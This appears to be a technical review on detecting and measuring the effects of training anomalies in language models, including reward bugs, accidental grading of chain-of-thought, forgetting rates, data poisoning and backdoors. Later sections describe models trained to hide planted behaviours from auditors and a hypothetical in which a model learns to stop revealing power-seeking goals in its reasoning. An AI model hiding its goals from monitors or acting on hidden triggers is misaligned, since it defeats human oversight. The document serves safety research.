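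Chen and colleagues prove a limit that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. Suppose that training changes the model no more than a rerun does, so the starting model is effectively just another rerun. Together with $k$ real reruns, that makes $k+1$ models. One of them may be the odd one out, meaning that it is further from each of the others than any two of the others are from each other. At most one model can be in that position, and each is equally likely to be. The chance that it is the starting model is therefore

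$$p\le\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With four reruns, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.2, however large the difference is. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later trained 20. Every one was further from the start than any two were from each other, so $p$ was at most 1/21. The 20 reruns give 190 pairwise distances, but these do not lower the smallest possible $p$.

The researchers acknowledge that the assumption behind this limit is slightly artificial, because the starting model is the origin of all the reruns rather than one of them.

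Comparing two sets of reruns takes less compute. Suppose there are four runs of each kind, and the kind of run has no effect on the distance. Then all 70 ways of dividing the eight distances into two groups of four are equally likely. Only two of them put the four largest distances in one group, so $p$ for a complete separation is at most 2/70, or about 0.03. The distances for supervised fine-tuning and preference training at 29 updates separated this way. A developer could replay a short segment four times with the bad batch and four times without it, and measure how far each replay moved from the starting checkpoint. If the two sets of distances didn't overlap, swapping the batch would almost certainly have made a difference, though swapping an ordinary batch might have done so too.

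Treating the range of a few reruns as the limit of normal variation is risky. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) uses the range of three repeated runs and warns that it may understate the real variation. A fourth ordinary run has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the first three, because it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or last among the four.

### Ranking the suspected bracket

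Few developers could afford 19 reruns of a large training run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) recommends estimating noise in test scores more cheaply, by measuring how much the scores vary over the last few checkpoints of a single run. The developer of a model with a suspected bracket can also estimate ordinary variation from the rest of the same run.

Suppose the run has 99 control brackets of the same width. The developer chooses a score, such as the size of the change in answers to a fixed set of prompts, and calculates it for all 100 brackets. If the suspected bracket is really ordinary, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of coming first is 1 in 100. In general, with $m$ control brackets, $b$ of which score at least as high as the suspected one,

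$$p=\frac{1+b}{m+1}$$

With 99 controls, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.01. If three controls score at least as high, $p$ is 0.04. These values follow from the ranking argument, which Chen and colleagues did not try on brackets.

The test needs no extra training, but it needs many checkpoints. A hundred neighbouring brackets of 250 updates cover 25,000 updates and require 101 checkpoints. The first phase of the largest K2-Horizon model, with one checkpoint every 5,000 updates, would give 42 brackets, so $p$ could not go below about 0.024. Many reinforcement-learning runs are much shorter than this phase.

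The test's main weakness is that it assumes all the brackets are comparable. If the learning rate falls steadily to zero and the anomaly comes 90% of the way through training, the weights move only about a fifth as far in the suspected bracket as in an average one. Even if the bad batch doubled the change in its bracket, about 80 of the 99 controls would still show a larger change. The developer can correct for this by dividing each score by the learning rate. Another option is to use only the nearest brackets as controls, but with 19 of them the smallest possible $p$ rises to 0.05.

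Changes in the data can have the opposite effect. If office tasks were added to the training mix only in the suspected bracket, that bracket could easily rank first even if every reward was correct.

If a bug occurred at a random moment, the ranking would be valid even with a changing learning rate, because each of the 100 brackets would have had the same chance of being the suspected one, though the test would be less likely to detect a late anomaly. But real bugs tend to appear at particular times. For example, the smaller of Anthropic's two errors was concentrated late in training.

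The developer also has to choose the score in advance. If they try eight independent tools and report the best result, there is roughly an 8% chance that at least one reaches $p = 0.01$ by chance. With 10,000 features, about 100 would reach it by chance. One solution is to score every bracket by the largest change in any feature, so there is still only one ranking.

The same ranking works for replays. The developer replaces the bad batch in one replay and a different ordinary batch in each of 19 others, then measures how far each replay ends from a replay with nothing replaced. If replacing the bad batch makes the largest difference, $p$ is 0.05. This compares the bad batch with other batches directly, and each replay can be short.

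### What a clean result rules out

Even if the suspected bracket ranks in the middle, or the developer checks 1,000 answers from the later checkpoint and finds nothing wrong, the bad behaviour could still be present. The remaining question is how common it could be.

For a behaviour that appears in a share $r$ of answers, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent answers is $(1-r)^n$. The largest rate that would still escape notice 5% of the time is the solution of

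$$(1-r)^n=0.05\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad r\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, if 1,000 answers are all clean, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which is 30 times the one-in-10,000 rate in Goodfire's medical-advice experiment. To rule out a rate that low with the same confidence, the developer would need about 30,000 clean answers.

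The rule also applies to training runs. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) proposes that people who publish fine-tuned models report how many training runs they made, how many failed, and an upper limit on the failure rate. The study ran each of 36 training recipes 59 times, the fewest runs that can show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, and only if none fail. A good average is not enough. Most runs of one recipe scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several scored close to chance.

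The limit of $3/n$ applies only to the kind of prompt the developer tested. If just 10 of the 1,000 prompts concern the affected subject, the rate of bad answers on that subject could still be as high as 26%. If the grader detects only half of the bad answers, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

A hidden trigger is the extreme case. Suppose a few bad episodes taught the model to misbehave only after a particular error message from a software tool, and no test prompt contains that message. Collecting more clean answers would not show the developer what happens after the message. Activation tools would have the same problem, but weight differences are a partial safeguard because calculating them requires no test texts.

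### An effect in 1.5 of every 100,000 episodes

Anthropic and OpenAI have both graded chains of thought by accident. OpenAI later found that, in some of its reinforcement learning, the language models grading the attempts could also read the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's argument that this did little harm. The reviewer mostly agrees, and says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had.

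OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores. A measure of how well an overseer can monitor the model through its reasoning also stayed about the same over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitoring score unaffected. It did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes.

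Redwood Research describes a way for all of this to be true while the training did serious damage. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected episodes, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned in its reasoning that it wanted power, and that the grader gave it a lower score only in those cases. Over the course of training, the model could learn to stop mentioning such goals. The share of all episodes in which this happened would be

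$$0.015\times0.001=0.000015$$

or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review misprints this as 1.5 in 10,000.) The rest of the model's reasoning would be unchanged, so the monitoring score would stay flat.

Such a small share can still be a lot of training. The reviewer guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, which would put about 150 million in the episodes from his example. It is unclear whether that is enough to teach the model to hide its goals. He considers this kind of suppression plausible but unlikely, at about 3%, and thinks the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful.

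By the rule of three, someone would have to read about 200,000 random episodes, and find them all clean, to rule out a rate of 1.5 in 100,000. If they read only episodes scored by the affected grader, 3,000 would be enough, because the rate among those is 0.1%. They should choose episodes from early in the affected training, since later ones might be clean only because the model had already learned to keep quiet. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI may already have read enough episodes to notice this problem, but has not published evidence that settles the question.

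The evidence about the graders has a similar gap. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders that could not see it but had slightly different instructions. The reviewer points out that those last two might disagree 3% of the time, so an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning would go unnoticed. He suggests reporting the average difference between the two kinds of grader's scores, divided by the normal spread of rewards in training, which would at least indicate how strong the pressure on the reasoning was.

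### Planting an anomaly of known size

The best way to make a clean result more convincing is to run a positive control, which shows that the same test can detect a similar anomaly when one is present. The developer replays the segment several times and adds bad episodes to some of the replays. Someone who doesn't know which replays contain them then runs the test exactly as before.

Chen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning as a positive control, and their tool detected it easily. That is a useful basic check, but it is weak evidence that the tool would detect ten bad episodes. The developer should plant anomalies of several sizes, perhaps 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 episodes, and find the smallest that the test reliably detects. If the test usually finds 100 episodes but not 10, a clean result for the real bracket is evidence against an effect as large as that of 100 planted episodes, but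 smaller effects remain possible.

One successful detection doesn't show that the test is reliable. Even if it finds the anomaly in 10 replays out of 10, it could still miss as many as 26% of such anomalies. Finding it in 59 out of 59 lowers that limit to about 5%.

The planted episodes should resemble the real ones in subject, reward and rarity. For an error in grading the chain of thought, the developer could penalize the model for mentioning some harmless topic in its reasoning, in the same kind of task and equally rarely. OpenAI ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning, and all but one involved more affected episodes than the training of any of its released models. Redwood Research finds the experiments compelling for the properties they covered, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But other properties may change at different speeds, and its reviewer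 would like to see experiments on the ones that worry him more, such as whether the model occasionally mentions bad intentions.

The developer also has to check directly that the model learned the planted lesson. Otherwise, when a test detects nothing, the test may be too weak or there may have been nothing to find. Training data can easily teach the wrong lesson. Chen and colleagues wanted to use preference training to teach a model to prefer correct function calls to incorrect ones, but all 900 answers they had collected as incorrect were long passages of reasoning with no usable function call. The model would have learned to prefer a format instead of correct calls. They caught the problem before training and rebuilt the data.

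Finally, some of the planted anomalies should depend on a trigger that the person choosing the test prompts doesn't know about. The test will probably miss many of these, and the share it misses is a rough estimate of how often it would miss a real anomaly that depends on an unknown trigger.

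## How fast the traces fade in continued training

A developer who tests a checkpoint long after the bad batch may find nothing because the effect has faded. Researchers measure how quickly this happens by inserting something recognisable into training and testing for it repeatedly as ordinary training continues. Nearly all the language-model results concern text memorized in pretraining, so they are only a rough guide to how long the effects of a reward bug last.

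### Invented facts in OLMo

The most detailed measurements come from Chang and colleagues, who inserted invented facts into OLMo's pretraining. GPT-4 wrote 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as a Martian government led by someone called Zorgon. The researchers inserted 40 passages once, another 40 ten times in identical wording, and the remaining 40 ten times with different wording each time, with 100 updates between insertions. After 1,000 updates, they stopped inserting passages and trained on ordinary text for another 1,500.

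The researchers tested the model with unfinished sentences, called probes. Some probes repeated a sentence from the passage, some reworded one, and some required the model to combine several facts. For each probe, they recorded the log-probability $\ell$ the model gave the right ending. This value jumped after each insertion, most for the exact wording and least for combined facts, and then fell again.

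Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains $t$ updates after the last peak:

$$R(t)=\frac{\ell(t)-\ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}}-\ell_{\text{before}}}$$

If the log-probability of an ending rises from −10 to −8 and later falls to −9, for example, the retainability is 0.5.

When Chang and colleagues plotted average retainability against the logarithm of $t$, it fell in nearly a straight line:

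$$R(t)\approx a\,\log_{10}\frac{\tau}{t}$$

Here $a$ is the share of the original gain that the model loses each time the amount of further training grows tenfold, and $\tau$ is the number of updates after which none of the gain is left. For the exact wording of passages that OLMo-7B had seen ten times partway through pretraining, $a$ was 0.25 and $\tau$ was about 25,000 updates, or 105 billion tokens.

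Suppose the ten insertions made an ending 7.4 times as likely, an increase of 2 in its log-probability. After 1,000 updates, 35% of that increase, or 0.7, would remain, so the ending would still be twice as likely as before the insertions. After 10,000 updates, it would be only 1.2 times as likely.

The second of these figures is much less certain, because the measurements stopped after about 1,500 updates. Chang and colleagues call the relationship a power law, but a true power law removes the same proportion of what is left with each tenfold increase, so it never reaches zero. Their line subtracts the same amount each time. A power law that agrees with the line at 10 and 1,500 updates looks much like it in between, but the two differ considerably later on:

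| Updates after the peak | Left according to the fitted line | Left according to a matching power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 85% |
| 100 | 60% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 21% |
| 100,000 | nothing | 13% |

The zero point is therefore a convenient way to compare experiments, but not good evidence that an effect has disappeared by then.

The fitted rates also cover only passages that the model saw ten times, while an isolated bad batch is more like the passages it saw once. There is some evidence that the effect of a single exposure also fades gradually, since the memorization score that Choi and colleagues measured in GPT-2 declined this way after its peak. They did not fit a rate to the decline.

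### Repetition

Identical copies gave OLMo a larger initial gain than paraphrases did, but that gain usually faded faster, and by the end the two gains were about equal. For exact wording at the same stage of training, the model lost 25% of the gain per tenfold increase with copies and 21% with paraphrases. The smaller OLMo-1B, however, lost its gain slightly faster with paraphrases at this stage.

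A bug that rewards the same habit in many different tasks is more like a set of paraphrases than a set of copies, so the developer should test for the habit in new tasks as well as check the original episodes. In five of six comparisons with OLMo-7B, the ability to combine facts also faded more slowly than memory of the exact wording, so a test based only on the original text might measure the part of the effect that disappears first.

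Repetition appears to have the opposite effect in another study. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) tested whether an attacker could still tell that a model had trained on a particular example. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on an extra batch, then continued training both it and an untouched copy on ordinary data. This is a better control than comparing a model with its own earlier state, as the retainability formula does, because ordinary training affects both copies.

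When an image classifier trained on the batch ten times, the attack's precision took about 20,000 updates to fall below 70% (guessing would give 50%). When the classifier trained on the batch only once, precision was already below 70% after 200 updates.

These results are compatible with those from OLMo. Jagielski and colleagues compared ten exposures with one and measured how long the effect took to fall below a fixed level. A larger effect takes longer to reach that level even if it shrinks at the same rate. The OLMo experiments instead compared ten copies with ten paraphrases and measured the share of the gain that remained.

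Jagielski and colleagues also inserted random strings of tokens, called canaries, into the training of a small language model. They then ranked each canary among all the strings they could have chosen, according to how likely the model found it. The result is the canary's exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of possible strings})-\log_2(\text{rank of the true string})$$

Chance would give an exposure of about 1, which puts the true string halfway down the list. The canaries, some of which had appeared 100 times in the inserted batch, reached an exposure of only about 2, a quarter of the way down, and returned to the chance level within 10,000 updates. In a speech-recognition model, canaries that appeared 20 times in the training data had an exposure of 14 when the researchers removed them, 5.6 after 10,000 more updates, and about 2 after another 40,000.

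### Learning rate, batch size and model size

A lower learning rate slows forgetting, as the propagation formula predicts. Late in OLMo-7B's pretraining, the learning rate was less than half its value at the intermediate checkpoint, and the zero point for exact wording moved from 25,000 to about 93,000 updates. When Chang and colleagues trained the checkpoints at the same constant learning rate, the late checkpoint no longer forgot more slowly.

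The timing of an anomaly matters most when the learning rate changes suddenly. Jagielski and colleagues cut their image classifier's learning rate to a tenth during training. The classifier forgot examples from just before the cut much more slowly than examples from just after it, because the learning rate was ten times higher when it trained on the earlier ones. A bad batch just before a sharp cut is therefore especially worrying.

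Smaller batches seem to make forgetting much faster when measured in tokens, but less so when measured in updates. When Chang and colleagues reduced the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the zero point fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Each update used a sixteenth as many tokens, so the zero point in updates fell only from 25,000 to about 11,000. The researchers also reset the optimizer's averages for the small-batch runs but not for the original ones, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

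Larger models generally appear to forget more slowly. For the exact wording of repeated passages, the zero point was about 9,500 updates for OLMo-1B and 25,000 for OLMo-7B. However, OLMo-1B's standard learning rate at that stage was 60% higher, which may explain some of the gap. Among the image classifiers, size made little difference, except that the largest forgot difficult examples more slowly.

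The recent work on Pythia offers a possible explanation. Eichin and colleagues found that weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, worked against frequently repeated texts, as did updates from other data. Both effects were weaker in larger models, and in the largest ones weight decay helped slightly.

Weight decay alone removes traces slowly. With strength $\lambda$ and learning rate $\eta$, it multiplies the difference between two runs by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each update. At $\eta=0.0003$ and $\lambda=0.1$, this removes about 3% of the difference in 1,000 updates and 26% in 10,000. Most of the fading in OLMo must therefore have had other causes.

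### Whether forgetting stops

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) suggests that some of what a model memorizes never fades. The researchers trained language models of up to 13 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, trained them once on a batch of held-out articles, and then resumed normal training. They measured how often the model's top guess for the next token in the held-out articles was correct. This accuracy fell quickly, then levelled off. Its lowest value, which they call the forgetting baseline, was higher in larger models.

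But a model can correctly predict many tokens in an article it has never seen, and a larger model usually predicts more. The baseline would therefore rise with size even if the models had retained nothing from the inserted articles. To show that the models retained something, one would have to subtract the score of a model that never trained on those articles.

Repetition provides better evidence because it changed the baseline within a single model. When Tirumala and colleagues inserted the articles several times in a row, the baseline rose by about one percentage point. This small increase suggests that some of the extra memorization lasted. Spacing out the repetitions or inserting the articles at a different point in training made hardly any difference.

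The model kept becoming less confident about the inserted articles even after its share of correct guesses had levelled off, so accuracy can stay flat while the model is still changing. The levelling off may also be partly due to the models going through the same articles many times. Once a model fits its data well, further passes may disturb its other memories less than new data would.

### When a trace is hidden rather than gone

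Whether a model seems to have forgotten a batch depends on the test. Jagielski and colleagues trained an image classifier on the extra batch ten times. About 20,000 updates later, its accuracy on that batch had stopped falling, so by the usual measure it seemed to have forgotten the batch. But the attacker could still identify the examples with about 70% precision. Normal test scores at a late checkpoint are therefore weak evidence that a bad batch left no trace.

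An observer who knows exactly how a model was trained can detect even more. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier by giving the attacker all the training data and the batch order. The attacker could then repeat the training with and without a given example and check which version matched the real model. This worked 97% of the time, even when the example came from the fifth pass through the data and the model had trained for 95 passes in total. Without that knowledge, the attack became steadily less accurate as training continued.

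A developer with a complete training state and data log is in much the same position as this attacker. By comparing two replays, the developer may be able to measure a difference long after the random effects of other batches have hidden it from anyone who has only the finished model. But in a large run, rounding noise may limit this advantage to short stretches of training.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved how random data hides an example in a very simple case, in which a model learns the average of a set of random points. They considered two runs that start identically, except that the first update uses a point $v$ in one run and its opposite, $-v$, in the other. After $k$ further updates on random points, a standard measure of how easily one can tell the two runs apart, called the Rényi divergence, satisfies

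$$D_\alpha\le\frac{2\alpha}{k}\,v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v$$

where $\Sigma$ describes the spread of the ordinary points and $\alpha$ selects the version of the measure. Twice as much further training halves this limit, while a point twice as far from the average makes it four times as large. The formula agrees with the experiments in that unusual examples remain detectable for longer, but nobody has shown that it holds for language models.

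In some cases, an example's effect never fades. Jagielski and colleagues constructed a task in which a program had to sort points from three natural groups into two. A single unusual point determined which groups the program merged, and those groups stayed merged after the program received more data. The researchers had to design the data carefully to produce this result, so it shows that permanent effects are possible but doesn't show that they are common.

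### Email addresses that came back

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that language models can produce personal data again after apparently forgetting it. They added email addresses to Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL and two newer models on it. Ten times during training, they gave the current checkpoint 25,000 random prompts and searched its answers for the addresses. Some addresses appeared, disappeared and later appeared again, typically after the model had trained on other text that overlapped with them.

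Other addresses did not appear in the model's output at the first checkpoint after it had seen them, but did at a later one. These made up as much as a third of the memorized addresses, depending on the experiment. To test whether overlapping text caused this, Borkar and colleagues went back to the checkpoint before each late appearance, removed training text containing names from the address, and trained again. Only 10 of 177 such addresses still appeared.

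The removal experiment is fairly good evidence that the later text mattered. However, retraining can also change which addresses a model produces, so removing unrelated text would probably have eliminated some too. In a separate test with four addresses, the researchers replaced all the data between the first exposure and the late appearance, and the addresses still appeared in about 36% of the trials. Later training on particular names therefore makes an address more likely to appear, but no single text is necessary.

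It is less clear that the model was remembering the address. If later text often mentions someone called John McCarthy, a model could guess "john.mccarthy" followed by a common domain without having seen the address. Removing the later text does not rule out such a guess. A better test would give the same later text to a model that never saw the original address.

The search also records only whether an address appears in the answers, so tiny changes in probability could make a borderline address appear or disappear. Some apparent forgetting and recovery may therefore be noise. Similarly, when Eichin and colleagues checked a published list of texts that Pythia had supposedly memorized, they could not reproduce 10% to 20% of those they sampled, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

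Still, a plausible explanation is that the first exposure raised the address's probability slightly, but not enough for the model to produce it, and related text later raised it above the cutoff. Borkar and colleagues also cite earlier work by Duan and colleagues that uncovered hidden memories with random noise instead of related text. A developer who has fixed a reward bug should therefore repeat the tests after any later training on the same subject, even if an earlier checkpoint passed them.

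### Relearning as a test

If a model retains part of a lesson it seems to have forgotten, it might relearn that lesson from a few new examples faster than a model that never learned it. The OLMo experiments offer a little evidence about this, because the researchers measured how much the model gained each time they repeated a fact. The first exposure gave the largest gain, and later exposures gave smaller, roughly equal gains. If relearning were faster, the later exposures should have given larger gains than the first.

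However, only 100 updates separated the exposures, so the model retained much of its earlier gain. A fair test of relearning would begin only after that gain had nearly disappeared. The same new example might then produce a larger gain in the model that had seen the fact before than in one that had not.

A developer could run this test on two replays, one with the bad batch and one without it. The developer would continue training both until the usual tests showed no difference between them, then train copies of each on the same few new examples of the fault. If the copies from the replay with the bad batch consistently learned the fault faster, the batch would have left a hidden trace. As with other replays, this would take several runs of each kind.

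### From memorized text to rewarded behaviour

In pretraining, the model learns to imitate an inserted passage, which often contains facts absent from its earlier training data. A reinforcement-learning episode may add little new information, because the model generated it, but rewarding it can still strengthen a tendency that affects many answers.

How quickly later training removes that habit may depend on how often the model uses it. Predicting ordinary training text doesn't require knowing about Zorgon's government, so OLMo forgot the invented facts without anyone correcting them. A habit of leaving things out of the chain of thought could affect almost every later episode, which gives correct rewards many chances to remove it if it leads to worse answers. If the habit appears only in requests for misuse reports, later training may rarely affect it, as with the rare memorized texts in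 Pythia.

How much of the effect remains also depends on how much training follows the anomaly. If the OLMo line applied to a reward bug, 48% of the initial effect would remain after 300 updates and 35% after 1,000. Many reinforcement-learning runs are not much longer than that, and the effect of an anomaly late in a run would have even less time to fade. This is another reason to take the smaller of Anthropic's two errors seriously, although the remaining share doesn't show whether the initial effect was large enough to matter.

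The effects of scattered anomalies can also add up. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model gradually learns a fact if it sees the fact again before the previous gain has disappeared, and never learns it if the gaps are too long. If a reward bug affects one batch in ten, each affected batch arrives long before the effect of the last one has faded, so the total effect could keep growing as long as the episodes reinforce the same behavior. The effect of Anthropic's 8% error could begin to fade only once the bug was fixed or the affected tasks stopped.

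To measure retainability for a reward bug, a developer could continue the two replays and track a behaviour $b$ in both of them, such as how often the model leaves relevant information out of its reasoning on a fixed set of prompts:

$$R(n)=\frac{b_{\text{with}}(n)-b_{\text{without}}(n)}{b_{\text{with}}(0)-b_{\text{without}}(0)}$$

Here $n=0$ is the point at which the bad batch has had its full initial effect. Unlike the original formula, this version subtracts the effect of ordinary training on the behaviour. But if the initial difference is close to zero, a little noise can make the ratio enormous. Chang and colleagues had to discard outliers for this reason, and a single bad episode would often cause the same problem. When it does, the developer should report the two differences separately, with the variation between replays, instead of calculating a ratio.

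## When the behaviour outlasts the trace

A developer may find a clear difference between the checkpoints from before and after a bad batch, but find nothing when diffing the final model thousands of updates later. The model may have lost the behaviour, or it may still have it in a form that the tool can't detect. To find out how often the second happens, researchers would have to teach a model a behaviour, continue training it on other data, and measure both the behaviour and its trace throughout. Nobody appears to have published that experiment. Related experiments make it plausible that a behaviour can outlast its trace, but each omits part of the test.

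### Mixing ordinary text into narrow training

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* provides the closest evidence. It introduced the Activation Difference Lens, which averages the differences between two models' activations on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues trained three small models (Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B) on 40,000 documents containing false claims about baking, a vote on abortion in Kansas, or the approval of a drug. They then repeated the training with ordinary web text mixed in, ranging from 4,000 texts (0.1 per document) to 80,000 (2 per document).

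Even 4,000 extra texts weakened the trace considerably. In Llama it fell to the baseline level. In the other two models it declined more gradually, and in Qwen a few words related to the false claims remained at every ratio. With 80,000 extra texts, adding the average difference to the activations of any of the three models hardly made its answers more like the training documents.

The researchers also measured how firmly each model held the false belief. They averaged three tests: a multiple-choice question with a true and a false answer, open questions graded by a language model, and a task in which the model read a true and a false account and reasoned about which was more likely. Llama's belief score fell along with its trace, but Qwen and Gemma lost considerably less of the belief, so they are better evidence of a behaviour outlasting its trace. However, the graders discarded ambiguous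 answers to the open questions, so a model that had only become vaguer about the false claim could still score well on that test.

With equal amounts of the two kinds of text, none of the agents that tried to work out the training objective averaged more than 2 out of 5. The agents could clearly no longer identify the details, but some may still have recognised the topic. For false facts, a grade of 2 means that the agent named the right topic, which Minder and colleagues counted as a success in their main experiment.

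The likely explanation is that the lens detects a constant push towards the training subject, which stops helping the model once the training includes ordinary text. The model then does better if it uses the baking claims only in texts about baking, and the belief can survive without the push. Consistent with this, removing the average difference from the mixed models did less harm to their predictions of the false documents. Running the models on texts about cakes may still reveal a trace of the belief.

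The main limitation here is the order of the data. Minder and colleagues mixed in the ordinary text during training, so it may have prevented the shift from forming. After an accident, ordinary training would have to remove a shift that already exists. There is some reason to expect this, since the shift seems to make predictions of ordinary text worse. But ordinary text would rarely mention oven temperatures, so it would do little to correct the false claim. If this is right, the trace would disappear before the belief. Someone could test this with fairly little compute by training one of the unmixed models on 80,000 ordinary texts and measuring the belief and the trace every few hundred updates.

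Minder and colleagues did a similar experiment with models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice, which can make a model misbehave on other subjects too. This time they mixed in ordinary conversations. They measured how often a coherent answer received a very low score for good conduct. Mixing reduced this share slightly at most, and the subject of the bad advice affected it much more. The trace weakened more than the behaviour did, but it did not vanish, and agents that could see it still did better than agents that could not see it but could ask 50 questions.

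### Large changes that leave little to read

A trace can also be faint from the start. Chat training changes behaviour about as much as anything developers do, but it left the lens little to detect. Minder and colleagues compared three models with their base versions, and the one exception was a set of seven Chinese phrases in Qwen, with meanings such as "on this basis" and "under the circumstance". It is unclear whether these had anything to do with chat training. The researchers didn't have the real chat data and used a public collection instead, so the grader may have missed some relevant words. Even so, a blank result from this tool doesn't rule out a large change in behaviour.

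A faint trace may still help an investigator. Minder and colleagues also examined three models that other researchers had trained to interpret medical images, food pictures or satellite images. The trace was almost absent by the usual measures, but an agent that saw only the output of the lens described the training better than an agent that could ask the models 50 questions. The first agent did worse when it could also ask five questions, because it got sidetracked describing imaginary pictures to the models. A developer should therefore read a tool's raw output before accepting a summary score of zero.

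### Narrow training that stayed visible

There is also evidence that the trace of a narrow change can survive in a final-model diff that spans a lot of ordinary training. The false facts remained detectable when the diff also included all of chat training.

But the narrow training came last in these models, so the experiment can't show whether its trace would survive later training. The result is most encouraging for an anomaly near the end of a run, like the smaller of Anthropic's two errors. Even that case is only partly similar, because Anthropic's affected episodes shared their batches with ordinary ones.

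### Planted behaviours after further training

Security researchers have studied whether a behaviour survives later training. They plant a behaviour, usually a backdoor that needs a trigger, and then train the model on clean data. An unusual response to an unusual trigger is unlikely to have come from anywhere else, so seeing it after the clean training is good evidence that the model kept it.

The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues. According to Zhang, Rando and colleagues in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), it shows that safety training may fail to overwrite a behaviour planted through fine-tuning, but the planting used a large amount of bad data, which makes it a poor stand-in for a small accident. *Sleeper Agents* is also one of the few cases in which researchers looked inside the model. A later literature review credits Hubinger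 and colleagues with probes, simple classifiers that read activations, which could detect when the model was about to act on the planted behaviour. However, a probe that works on one model doesn't compare two checkpoints or show whether the trace weakened during safety training.

Zhang and colleagues planted behaviours during pretraining instead. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety. Three of the four behaviours persisted: producing gibberish after a trigger, repeating a private prompt after a trigger, and favouring certain products or false facts. Some models still answered nearly every triggered prompt with gibberish, and this behaviour persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Without the trigger, they produced no more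 gibberish than normal models.

The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, did not persist in a usable form. This may be because safety training works directly against it by repeatedly training the model to refuse harmful requests, whereas ordinary conversations don't train a model to respond sensibly to the gibberish trigger. If so, it matters a great deal whether the training after an accident covers the same situations.

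Zhang and colleagues called a behaviour persistent if it was measurably more common than in a model without the bad data. They had no measurements of most of the behaviours from before the fine-tuning, because a base model doesn't yet hold conversations, so they can't show how much of each behaviour later training removed. They also judged persistence only by the models' output, so they can't show what happened to the internal traces.

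### How few examples it takes

The number of bad documents can matter more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 bad documents were enough to plant the gibberish behaviour in models of every size, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens.

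For an accident, the number of affected episodes would therefore be more informative than the share, which is what Anthropic published. A share of 0.01% could mean a dozen episodes or many thousands. But the planted documents all taught the same simple response to one trigger. Wrongly scored episodes may push the model in different directions and partly cancel out, so 250 of them could have much less effect than 250 planted documents.

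Souly and colleagues also tested what happens when the bad data stops. They took Pythia-6.9B halfway through its pretraining, taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and continued training it on clean data for at least 1,700 updates. They did this with three schedules for presenting the bad examples. All three versions of the model switched language almost every time at first, then less and less often, at different rates. One lost the behaviour faster than another initially, but retained more of it after 3,000 updates.

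Souly and colleagues tested only three versions, so they decline to draw conclusions about which schedule makes a behaviour last. The result still matters to anyone testing a checkpoint just after an accident. The three models had the same score but went on to forget at different speeds, so they must have differed internally. Their curves cross, as one would expect if the versions stored the behaviour in different mixtures of fast-fading and slow-fading directions, as in the mathematics of an earlier section. Comparing activations just after the planting might have revealed the difference, but Souly and colleagues measured only what the models wrote. They also didn't put the models through post-training, and they call earlier findings about whether planted behaviours survive it inconclusive.

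### Audits after a second stage of training

The *AuditBench* benchmark comes somewhat closer to comparing detection before and after further training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. In a second stage, they trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

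The milder version of the second stage trained the model on answers that did not reveal its hidden behaviour. The stronger version also used the model's own confessions as examples of what not to do. The following results are for models that had learned their behaviour from descriptions of it. After the milder version, the agent succeeded in 40.2% of investigations when it could only chat with the model, and in 46.9% on average when it also had one of five tools for reading or changing activations. After the stronger version, the same tools made the agent do 3.5 percentage points worse than chatting alone. Both groups of models had the same hidden behaviours, so the change in the second stage was enough to cancel the benefit of the tools.

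This happened even though the second stage left the original weight changes intact. Sheshadri and colleagues stored the hidden behaviour in one set of weight changes, froze it, trained a separate set for the second stage, and added the two together. The behaviour's whole footprint therefore remained in the weights, but an investigator with internal tools had more trouble finding the behaviour.

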